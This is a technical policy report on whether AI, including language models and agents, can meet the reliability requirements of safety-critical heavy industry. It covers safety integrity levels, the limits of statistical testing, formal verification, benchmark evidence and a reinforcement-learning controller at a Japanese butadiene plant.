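# Reliable and verifiable AI for safety-critical heavy industry, and whether policy can bring it about

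## How heavy industry sets and proves a reliability requirement

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could harm people or the environment, such as aircraft flight controls, railway signals, reactor shutdown systems and the controllers that keep a chemical plant within its pressure limits. Companies that build or run such systems generally have to meet a numerical limit on dangerous failure, and to show a regulator or an independent assessor that they meet it before the system goes into service. Verifiable AI here means AI whose relevant behaviour someone other than its maker can check against a stated requirement. Engineers want AI in these systems because it can handle surroundings too varied to write rules for. But today's general-purpose models lack the evidence required of older technology, and several governments have looked for ways to fund or require it. How hard that evidence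 is to produce depends on where the limits come from and what the industries accept as proof.

### From a tolerable risk to a number

No machine is free of risk, so safety engineers begin with the amount of risk people will accept. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context. An airliner and a military aircraft of the same design can have different tolerable risks. By this definition, a system is safe when its risk is below the tolerable level. Someone still has to turn that level into a target for designers of brakes or valves.

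An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, traces the best-known target back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That set a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all the systems on an aircraft combined. Adding up every hazard to check the total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airliner's systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways. It gave each an equal share of that limit, which is one in a billion per flight hour, or 10⁻⁹.

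The figure therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each distinct way of losing the aircraft through its systems, and the aircraft as a whole has a larger allowance. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982. It allows less severe failures to occur more often, up to 10⁻⁷ per hour if they could kill or seriously injure a few people and 10⁻⁵ if they significantly reduce safety margins. None of the inputs behind the 10⁻⁹ figure was carefully measured, but the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to it have been acceptably safe in service. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure looks, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen.

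Process plants, machinery makers and railways work from a different document, IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, or from sector standards that build on it. Its unit is the safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a pipeline climbs too high. Each function gets one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university teaching slides, give the ranges and some typical uses:

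| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures per demand | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Process shutdown |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Process shutdown |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Isolating an oil well, protecting a pipeline from overpressure |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Critical railway signalling functions |

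There are two columns of numbers because some safety functions run continuously and others are rarely used. A signalling system works all day, so it is measured by its failure rate per hour. An emergency shutdown may sit idle for years, so it is measured by how likely it is to fail when the plant needs it. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line at one demand a year. A SIL 2 function must fail less than once in a hundred demands if it is rarely used, or less than about once in a hundred years if it runs continuously.

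A risk analysis determines the required level. Suppose that the pressure in a vessel would exceed its limit once in ten years without protection, and that the operator can tolerate one rupture in 5,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail at most once in 500 demands, which corresponds to SIL 2. Analysts often split the risk reduction among several layers of protection. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish three SILs: the one the analysis requires, the one a manufacturer claims before installation, and the one operating records later support. For a new technology, the manufacturer's claim is the hardest to establish because no operating records exist yet.

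### Random failure and systematic failure

Numbers like these suit what engineers call random hardware failures, such as a relay sticking, a sensor drifting or a circuit board cracking. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but records from thousands of relays yield a failure rate, and engineers can calculate a rate for the whole system from the rates of its parts. The standard defence is redundancy. If a safety function acts when any two of its three pressure transmitters agree, it still works when one fails.

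A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification or design, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives the example of an input card in a safety controller. The card may break physically, but it may also fail because of a wrong requirement, a software fault or a lack of protection against humidity. Self-diagnosis that catches a broken card may miss the other causes. Adding more cards of the same design does not help either, since they all contain the same mistake and will fail at the same moment.

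All software failures are of this sort. Under the ISO definition reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, a bug is a pre-existing fault that causes a failure when certain input data activate it. Software does not wear out, but it can still seem to fail at random because its inputs come from the outside world and nobody knows when a combination that activates a bug will occur. It therefore makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software, even though the program itself contains nothing random.

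IEC 61508 accordingly puts two different demands under a single SIL. For random hardware failure, the engineer calculates a rate, shows that it falls within the required range, and also satisfies rules about the system's architecture. For software, the engineer selects techniques from checklists: formal or semi-formal specification, modular design, restricted programming languages, and several kinds of testing and analysis. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the standard uses levels instead of just a target rate because the calculated rate mainly covers hardware, so a software-heavy system could meet the target on paper and still contain a specification error.

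Aviation takes much the same approach. For a simple system, the FAA accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection. For a complex system, which may have too many states to list or need too many tests to run, it accepts "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour when the possible effects are worse. Aviation's software guidance offers no method for predicting a failure rate from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the guidance as stating that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

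So industry judges software largely by how people built and checked it. This policy is reasonable, but it leaves a gap. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that a safety function's SIL carries a reliability requirement that also applies to its software, yet IEC 61508 never requires anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had done so to an assessor's satisfaction.

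### Why testing runs out

The obvious way to close the gap is to run the finished software for a long time and count the failures. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). When a test of n hours produces no failures, the tester can reject with 95% confidence any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per hour.

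If a system runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. Supporting a claim of one failure in a billion hours therefore takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit running continuously. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure during the test raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

Ladkin and Littlewood's tables, computed from this rule, show that the amount of testing required varies widely. Demonstrating the upper limit of SIL 1 takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred units could accumulate in about four months. The upper limit of SIL 4 takes 300 million hours, or 34,000 years on one unit. When failures are counted per demand, however, SIL 4 takes only 30,000 failure-free demands, which a laboratory can simulate. Statistical testing is therefore feasible for a shutdown system that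 acts rarely, but not for a controller that must work correctly all the time and whose failure would be catastrophic.

Even a feasible test proves something only under strict conditions. The tester must detect every failure, and successive runs must be statistically independent. Ladkin and Littlewood also insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as the test inputs. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and the software then stops doing its critical job. The operating records contain no such episode because the maintainers saw no reason to log one. If a new customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the system will fail repeatedly, despite a spotless history in otherwise identical conditions. In a second case they describe, a developer had taken care to avoid any dependence on satellite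 navigation, but the software soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Two papers published in 1993 drew the general conclusion. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If a system just met that target, testing one copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. The rest of the paper examines the shortcuts people had proposed.

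One was to extrapolate. Programs improve as programmers remove bugs, so the trend might substitute for the missing hours of testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. At ten inputs a second, their target required a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. But this would also take too long, because the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take around 340,000 years.

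Another approach was to copy what works for hardware by having separate teams write three versions of the program and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. At higher reliability, testing can't establish independence either. Versions that failed together once in ten million hours would probably show no joint failure in a century of testing, and the testers would wrongly conclude that they were independent. Voting may well make software safer, but Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could show it makes software safe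 enough.

Their formulas give much shorter test times for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about sixteen months. This does not help aviation, because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one case of practical importance, though not in every case. Ashmore adds that where they can, merely following a standard may mean missing chances to reduce risk. This does not conflict with the 1993 result, which concerns extreme reliability requirements, whereas many industrial functions have much lower ones.

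The other 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini), examines evidence from testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice, and finds that each kind becomes insufficient as the requirement gets stricter. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but often one still several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. A society's honest choices are then to deploy the system knowing that confidence is limited, decline to deploy it, or openly set a weaker requirement, at least for the early years. The last is a political decision about acceptable risk, and Littlewood and Strigini wanted people to debate it as one rather than overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

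Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checks the results were correct. Requirements had also grown stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor had needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, and the plans for a newer British reactor called for 10⁻⁹. They also explained that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and on the evidence its design makes it possible to collect, correcting a common misreading that they had set a fixed numerical ceiling.

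In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini also argue that proofs and careful development are poor evidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, but better evidence that it contains no relevant fault. A program without faults has no failure rate to measure, so a strong case that a program is fault-free can support a claim about its long-run reliability that no feasible test could. They still treat freedom from faults as a probability, because nobody can be certain that a proof has covered everything.

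### Safety cases, specifications and proofs

In many industries the developer gathers all this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument starts with a main claim, for example that a shutdown function meets SIL 2 in a particular plant. It then breaks this into narrower claims that would together make it true: the sensors fail rarely enough, the logic responds correctly, the valve closes in time, and the staff test it often enough. Each of these needs its own evidence, such as failure records, a proof, measured closing times or a maintenance schedule. An assessor can then challenge any step of the argument. The National Academies committee notes that the approach works only if the developer defines the operating conditions (the range of situations for which the system is designed and approved) and the system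 stays in conditions like them.

Most of the narrower claims refer to a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. For a shutdown function, it covers how fast the system must respond, over what range of pressures, and what it must do when the power fails or a sensor gives invalid readings. Engineers must verify that the system meets the specification and separately validate that the specification is itself right. The FAA expects applicants to do both.

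Formal verification deals with the former. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and states a property in logic, for instance that the inlet valve and the drain valve are never open together. A computer then checks that no sequence of inputs can break the property. A controller with twenty on-off variables has about a million states, which a program can check one by one. Larger systems need methods that check whole sets of states at once. When the check succeeds, the result covers every case in the model, including those no tester would have thought of, so the 3/n rule does not apply.

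The proof cannot establish anything outside the model. If the drain valve leaks, or if the dangerous combination was really the inlet valve and the vent, the plant is unsafe even though the proof is correct. It is unclear how often this happens. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

People who call a system verifiable may mean that it has such a proof, or they may mean something weaker. Sometimes they mean that a simpler component, called a runtime monitor, checks the system as it operates and intervenes when the system is about to cross a limit. The system itself can then be complicated, even opaque, provided that engineers can verify the monitor and that the monitor has a safe action to take. A train can brake and a chemical plant can usually shut down, but an aircraft at cruising height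 cannot stop, so its monitor needs another controller to hand over to.

"Verifiable" can also mean that outsiders, such as a regulator or a buyer, can audit the evidence by inspecting the test data, design records and assumptions, and by repeating the important steps. An audit cannot make up for weak evidence, since an outsider may find that a company ran its tests honestly but for far too short a time. Without one, though, outsiders have to take the maker's word for the other two kinds of verification. A law that demands "verifiable AI" without specifying which meaning applies could be satisfied by a mathematical proof or by a folder of test reports.

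### Why a learned model fits badly

All of these methods assume that someone wrote down what the system should do and then built it to match. Machine-learning engineers instead collect examples, and an algorithm adjusts the millions or billions of numerical parameters in a neural network until its errors on the examples are small.

The first thing lost with machine learning is a complete specification. Consider a camera system that must recognise a person on a railway track. Nobody can define "person" in terms of pixels, which is why engineers use a neural network, and so the training examples take the place of the definition. Engineers can still state partial requirements, and can sometimes prove that the system meets them, but meeting them all does not guarantee that it recognises people. The National Academies committee concludes that the existing techniques against systematic failure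 are generally incompatible with technology that is not built from a specification. Many current safety standards do not address machine learning directly, and some sector standards forbid certain uses of it.

A trained network is also harder to review than a conventional signalling program, which an assessor can read line by line, asking why each branch is there. The network consists of parameters, and no single parameter has a meaning that an assessor could question. Researchers are working on ways to extract explanations from networks, but according to the committee, it is not possible to find the gaps in what a large model has learned by inspecting its internals. Trained networks therefore lack much of the development evidence that industry accepts in place of a measured failure rate.

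That leaves measured performance, which falls far short of the requirement. The committee notes that a 5% error rate is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems are expected to achieve 10⁻⁹. The two figures have different units, so the comparison is loose. A camera that classified ten images a second with 5% errors would make 1,800 mistakes an hour, but most would be harmless and the next image would correct many of them. Even so, this can't account for a difference of eight orders of magnitude, and the committee thinks statistical learning alone essentially cannot close the gap. The measured error rates of language models raise the same problem.

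Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Ladkin and Littlewood's demand for identical inputs is already a problem for ordinary software, but engineers can analyse the code or prove a property for inputs that no test included. With a learned model, nobody can rely on the output once the input falls outside what the training data covered. That boundary is hard to define, because an image consists of so many numbers that every new one lies far from all the others, and because developers often train on data collected for another purpose. Present methods also have difficulty detecting unfamiliar inputs, so the model may give a wrong answer without warning. Even small changes to an input can cause errors. In one well-known demonstration, researchers altered a picture of a school bus too slightly for people to notice,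 and the network classified it as an ostrich.

The problem is worst for general-purpose models, which are trained on enormous and varied collections of text and images. This breadth makes them useful, but it also means that nobody has defined the limits of the operating conditions on which a safety case depends.

Better models will make fewer errors, but they do not reduce the minimum testing needed to demonstrate a given failure rate. Even a network that never failed would need three billion hours of operation before a tester could claim a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from its record alone. Developers improve a network by retraining it, which can change its behaviour on any input, including those it used to handle correctly. Unless they can show that the old results still apply, they have to restart the count of failure-free hours with each new version.

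## Language models and AI agents measured against industrial requirements

On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary joint advice for companies that want to use AI near physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), with its Australian counterpart and the seven other agencies. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as opposed to office IT.

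The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing a plant's computer systems into layers:

| Level | What sits there | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Spotting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
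| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Improving workflows, analysing plant data alongside office data |

This list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common each one is. Predictive models, which estimate things like when a pump will need repair, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies also place AI agents at levels 4 and 5. These programs use a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as searching files and updating records.

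The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and that it can hallucinate, meaning it produces plausible but false information. They add that engineers usually build some randomness into a language model, so the same question can produce different answers.

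CISA and its partners do not forbid AI from influencing control, but they advise companies to limit active control without a human in the loop, to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to conventional automation or manual operation, and to push data out to the AI instead of giving it a permanent connection into the plant network. They cite no error rates for language models, so evidence for their warning has to come from other sources.

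### From errors per decision to failures per hour

In an often-quoted comparison, the National Academies committee contrasted machine learning's 95 percent with the 99.99999999 percent that safety requirements demand. Carchidi (2026) uses this comparison in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a policy report for the US-based New Lines Institute, to argue that today's general-purpose models are unsuitable for safety-critical work.

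The figure is less exact than it looks. The summary of the National Academies committee's report gives the gap as 97.0 versus 99.9999999 percent, a requirement with one fewer nine, which allows ten times as many errors. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, uses the second version in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. The committee did not focus on chatbots, and its evidence ends in 2024. Both versions also compare a per-image score with a requirement that industry usually states per hour.

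Converting one into the other takes two more facts, how often the system makes a decision and what share of its errors are dangerous:

dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × probability of error × share of errors that are dangerous

Suppose a company lets a model adjust the settings of a chemical reactor once a minute. The model gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, and one error in 100 is dangerous, while the rest only waste some energy. It would then cause 60 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, dangerous failures per hour, which is about one every ten weeks. This is 60 times the limit for SIL 1, the least demanding grade, which allows at most 10⁻⁵ per hour. To reach that limit, the model would have to cut its errors to one in 60,000 decisions. If it made only one decision an hour, it would reach the limit with its current error rate.

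The share of errors that are dangerous is the hardest of the three inputs to find. No benchmark supplies it, because it depends on the plant. The same wrong temperature may be harmless in one vessel and start a runaway reaction in another.

The National Academies committee argues that engineers can design a system that meets its target even though the machine-learning component does not, for instance by adding sensors of a different type or a mechanism that detects faults. In the reactor example, a separate shutdown function that fails once in 100 demands would bring the failure rate down to 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, within SIL 1. But the model's failures would trigger the shutdown about five times a year, which is too often for the per-demand limits to apply, so engineers would have to reassess the function under the hourly limits.

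### What tests of language models have found

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI, are bad at revealing low error rates. Developers tend to abandon a benchmark once models score 90 to 95%, and they blame the remaining errors on faulty answer keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether the answer keys were to blame. They gave several leading models the questions from 15 benchmarks, which covered subjects from school arithmetic to reading comprehension. Whenever a model disagreed with the answer key, they examined the question by hand and corrected or discarded it if it was faulty. One discarded problem described ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. They called the remaining questions "platinum" benchmarks because a perfect score was possible.

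Faulty answer keys often caused the apparent errors. On one set of simple word problems, cleaning reduced the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. Almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every set. The best, OpenAI's o1 on its high setting, scored perfectly on ten of the 15 sets but got two of 274 primary-school maths problems wrong. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 perform.

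The platinum sets contain 3,000 questions in total, which still limits what they can prove. By the 3/n rule, a model that answered every question correctly would show, with 95% confidence, an error rate below one in 1,000. That is the upper limit of SIL 3 for a function that acts only on demand. The result would apply to a plant only if its emergencies resembled the test questions, which include school arithmetic.

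Agents are harder to test because they act over many steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It tests whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, can predict when it is likely to fail, and limits the harm when it fails. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used one benchmark of 165 research and file-handling tasks and another of 26 airline customer-service tasks, after excluding 24 airline tasks that contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it.

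The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of attempts in which the agent completes it. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. All the models, including the newest, were inconsistent by this measure. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research tasks, while accuracy rose much more. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy with a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% with 0.84 on the other. These consistency scores also include how much the agent's actions and costs varied between runs.

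Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. Most also coped well when the researchers made some of their tools fail, although many still did worse when they reworded an instruction. On the research tasks, however, newer models were no better than older ones at telling their correct answers from their wrong answers. This matters for industry because one way to build a safe system from an imperfect component is to have the component hand over when it is unsure.

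These results do not establish a dangerous failure rate. Five attempts at 26 tasks are too few to reveal rare failures, and another language model judged whether the agents had broken rules. But inconsistency is a problem for any assessor, because an agent that completes a task in an acceptance test may fail at it in service under identical conditions.

Tests on industrial material are scarce. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions from the Certified Reliability Engineer exam. GPT-4 got up to 92% right, which shows that even an old model knew a good deal about reliability engineering, but not that the model itself was reliable. More recent tests cover professional work in general. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries. The best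 agent, using Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of them, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. These tests are deliberately hard and a failed task is not necessarily a dangerous one, so the results do not show how a model would perform on a narrow, well-defined safety function. They do suggest that agents should not be left unattended on long jobs.

### How errors add up over a long task

Restarting a plant can take hundreds of steps, and a low error rate per step can still mean a high one for the whole job. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody corrects a mistake, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ:

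| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

In Blocksworld, a classic planning test, a program has to find a series of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, on 600 problems that needed between two and 16 moves. The model solved 97.8% of them, but only 52.8% when the objects and actions were renamed to disguise the problems, and 37.3% when the new names were random strings. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every version in about a quarter of a second per problem, and its answers were guaranteed to be correct.

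On 110 larger problems, which needed 20 to 40 moves, o1-preview solved 23.6%. Errors compounding over more moves cannot alone explain this fall. Even if every small problem had needed just two moves and every large one 40, a constant error rate per move would have predicted about 64%. So the model must have made more errors per move on the larger problems. Of 100 problems that had no solution, it recognised 27 as impossible and confidently gave a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54, which in a plant is usually worse than giving none.

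Carchidi relies on these 2024 results, but newer models have surpassed them. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new planning problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none. GPT-5 solved 205, the best conventional planner 234, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, 245. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer when the problems were disguised. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. If GPT-5 had made uncorrected errors on 1% of steps, its chance of completing that plan would have been about three in 100 million. Either its error rate on this task was far lower, or it corrected its mistakes before answering, which the pⁿ formula does not account for.

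Gemini 3.1 Pro left almost a third of the problems unsolved, as did the conventional planners. A conventional planner returns either a valid plan or nothing, whereas a language model may return a plan that looks right but does not work. Corrêa and colleagues therefore ran every plan through a separate validation program. The language models also need clusters of specialised processors for problems that the planners attempt on a single ordinary processor core.

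### Whether better models and repeated checks close the gap

Progress like this is the best reason to doubt the sceptics. "LLMs Still Can't Plan" appeared in September 2024, and less than two years later a general-purpose model had beaten specialised planners on a hard test. Predictions about errors, however, have been too optimistic. Carchidi recalls that Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would be largely gone by 2025. In November 2025, Google's chief executive was still warning people not to trust AI blindly.

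Rabanser and colleagues don't assume that reliability will follow from capability, as some people do, because present models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They accept that a model that never makes mistakes is also perfectly consistent, but point out that two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. This matters because engineers can keep a model away from the tasks it fails on only if those tasks are recognisable and stay the same from one run to the next.

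Vendrow and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer simple mistakes, and error rates will probably keep falling. But the count of failure-free hours restarts with each new version, and developers now replace their models every few months, so a version might be replaced before a year-long test of it is finished.

Repeated checking can reduce a model's error rate, but it cannot remove errors that every run shares. Suppose a model errs once in 100 decisions, and the plant runs it three times and takes a majority vote. If the errors are independent, at least two of the three runs will be wrong together about three times in 10,000. But if one error in ten has a cause that every run shares, such as a misleading instruction, the combined error rate cannot fall below one in 1,000, however many runs the plant adds.

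The available evidence suggests that models share a large part of their errors. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, from the AI data company Toloka, reports a test of 18 models on routine business tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 52% of the tasks on all five attempts. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that result would imply that a single attempt succeeds 88% of the time. Yet even on the most generous scoring, the best result was about 60%, so GPT-5.5 was evidently failing on many of the same tasks every time.

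Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues asked models what "it" meant in a passage saying that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models tested, including ones from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, failed to identify "it" as the coffee. They also asked which of two events happened second. Two Google models and one from the French company Mistral named the first event more than 85% of the time. At that rate, a majority vote among the three would be wrong about 94% of the time, so voting would increase the error rate. These models are old and the examples were chosen because models failed on them, but Knight and Leveson found the same pattern of shared errors in programs written by people.

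Repetition catches errors that vary from run to run, and the low consistency scores imply that agents make many of these. Taking a vote across runs is therefore worthwhile, but multiplying error rates together is not a sound way to calculate its benefit. However, as agents become more consistent, running them again will reveal fewer of their mistakes.

A check that works differently from the model is much stronger. Valmeekam and colleagues recommend pairing a language model with a program that tests each proposed plan against the rules of the problem and releases only plans that pass. In earlier tests, this arrangement solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems, and it does not release wrong plans for the rest. A follow-up paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports that the arrangement improves o1's results and guarantees that every released plan follows the rules, which o1 alone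 cannot guarantee.

The guarantee, like a formal proof, covers only what the rules describe, and a refinery is much harder to describe completely than Blocksworld. Language models can help write the rules, since the National Academies committee found them effective at translating plain-language specifications into formal ones. Engineers would then have to check the translation, which is easier than checking every decision a model makes.

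### Advice to people, and what industry uses now

In most of the uses that CISA and its partners list near the equipment, the AI flags a problem or recommends an action, and a person decides what to do. A mistake then causes harm only if the person also misses it. If an operator caught nine in ten of the dangerous recommendations in the reactor example, the failure rate would fall tenfold. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that programmers could adopt AI coding assistants widely despite their errors because a person reviews the output. They say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

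But the AI itself affects how many mistakes the operator catches. The agencies warn that people who rely on it may lose the skills to run equipment manually and may miss whatever the AI misses. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, trouble can escalate before anyone notices. False alarms are another problem. The agencies describe a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and insists that false alarms be rare. Suppose that ten of its 1,000 generators are about to fail, and that the model detects nine of them but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. The staff will receive about 59 alarms, only nine of them genuine, and may well start ignoring them.

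Even so, this is a sensible place to use AI. The main risk the agencies name in the generator example is replacing equipment too early. If the model misses a failure, the company is no worse off than before, provided it has kept its ordinary inspections. A language model that summarises maintenance records for an engineer has a similar advantage, as long as the engineer can also look at the original records.

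There is less evidence about what companies have installed. Carchidi cites *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University observe that new technology spreads slowly in safety-critical fields and that language models are largely absent from them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also co-authored the agent reliability study, attribute this to the difficulty of anticipating, during testing, all the conditions a complex model might meet. Slow adoption is weak evidence about the technology itself, because an industry with long approval procedures would be slow to adopt a good system too. But it means there is little operating experience from which to estimate a failure rate.

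Carchidi also quotes Eric Marsden and Véronique Steyer, whose 2025 overview of AI and safety management describes a more modest role for these models. They expect AI to help by processing large volumes of reliability data and incident reports written in ordinary language. Like the National Academies committee, they argue that the usual methods of assuring software do not suit large neural networks. One reason they give is that a network can learn from new data, though a company can avoid this by insisting on a fixed version of a model.

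Some plants may acquire AI without intending to. CISA and its partners report that suppliers increasingly build it into industrial equipment, for example to predict changes in a power grid's frequency, and that some of these products need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to make suppliers disclose what AI a product contains and where the model runs, and to insist on being able to switch the AI off.

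## A chemical plant controlled by reinforcement learning

At a synthetic rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI program sets two valves on a distillation column, and no operator approves its decisions first. It ran the column for 35 days in early 2022, and the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it a year later. ENEOS Materials was a division of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The program comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control equipment. It learned one narrow task by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, and is not a language model.

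### Two valves and an unsteady supply of heat

The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant drives the separation, and steam makes up any shortfall. The liquid in the column has to stay close to a set level, or product quality suffers. Sudden changes in air temperature from rain or snow can upset the balance, as can a change in the mixture entering the column.

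Most plants would give this job to a PID controller, which compares a measurement with its target and corrects based on the size of the error, its build-up over time and its rate of change. Yokogawa (2022) explains that such controllers cope badly with several disturbances at once. *From Automation to Autonomy*, a set of Yokogawa slides (Chai, 2026), adds that two other methods had already failed on this column, one using a mathematical model to predict how the process would respond and the other using hand-written rules. Operators therefore set the valves themselves, day and night.

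In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and increasingly chooses the actions that earn more. Trying out valve settings on a real column full of flammable liquid would be dangerous, so the engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the program there. According to Chai, training took only 30 to 40 learning cycles. A program rewarded only for saving steam might let the product spoil, so the reward also has to cover quality and a steady level. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, told Yokogawa (2023) that the way to make the controller reliable was to build process engineers' knowledge into the reward.

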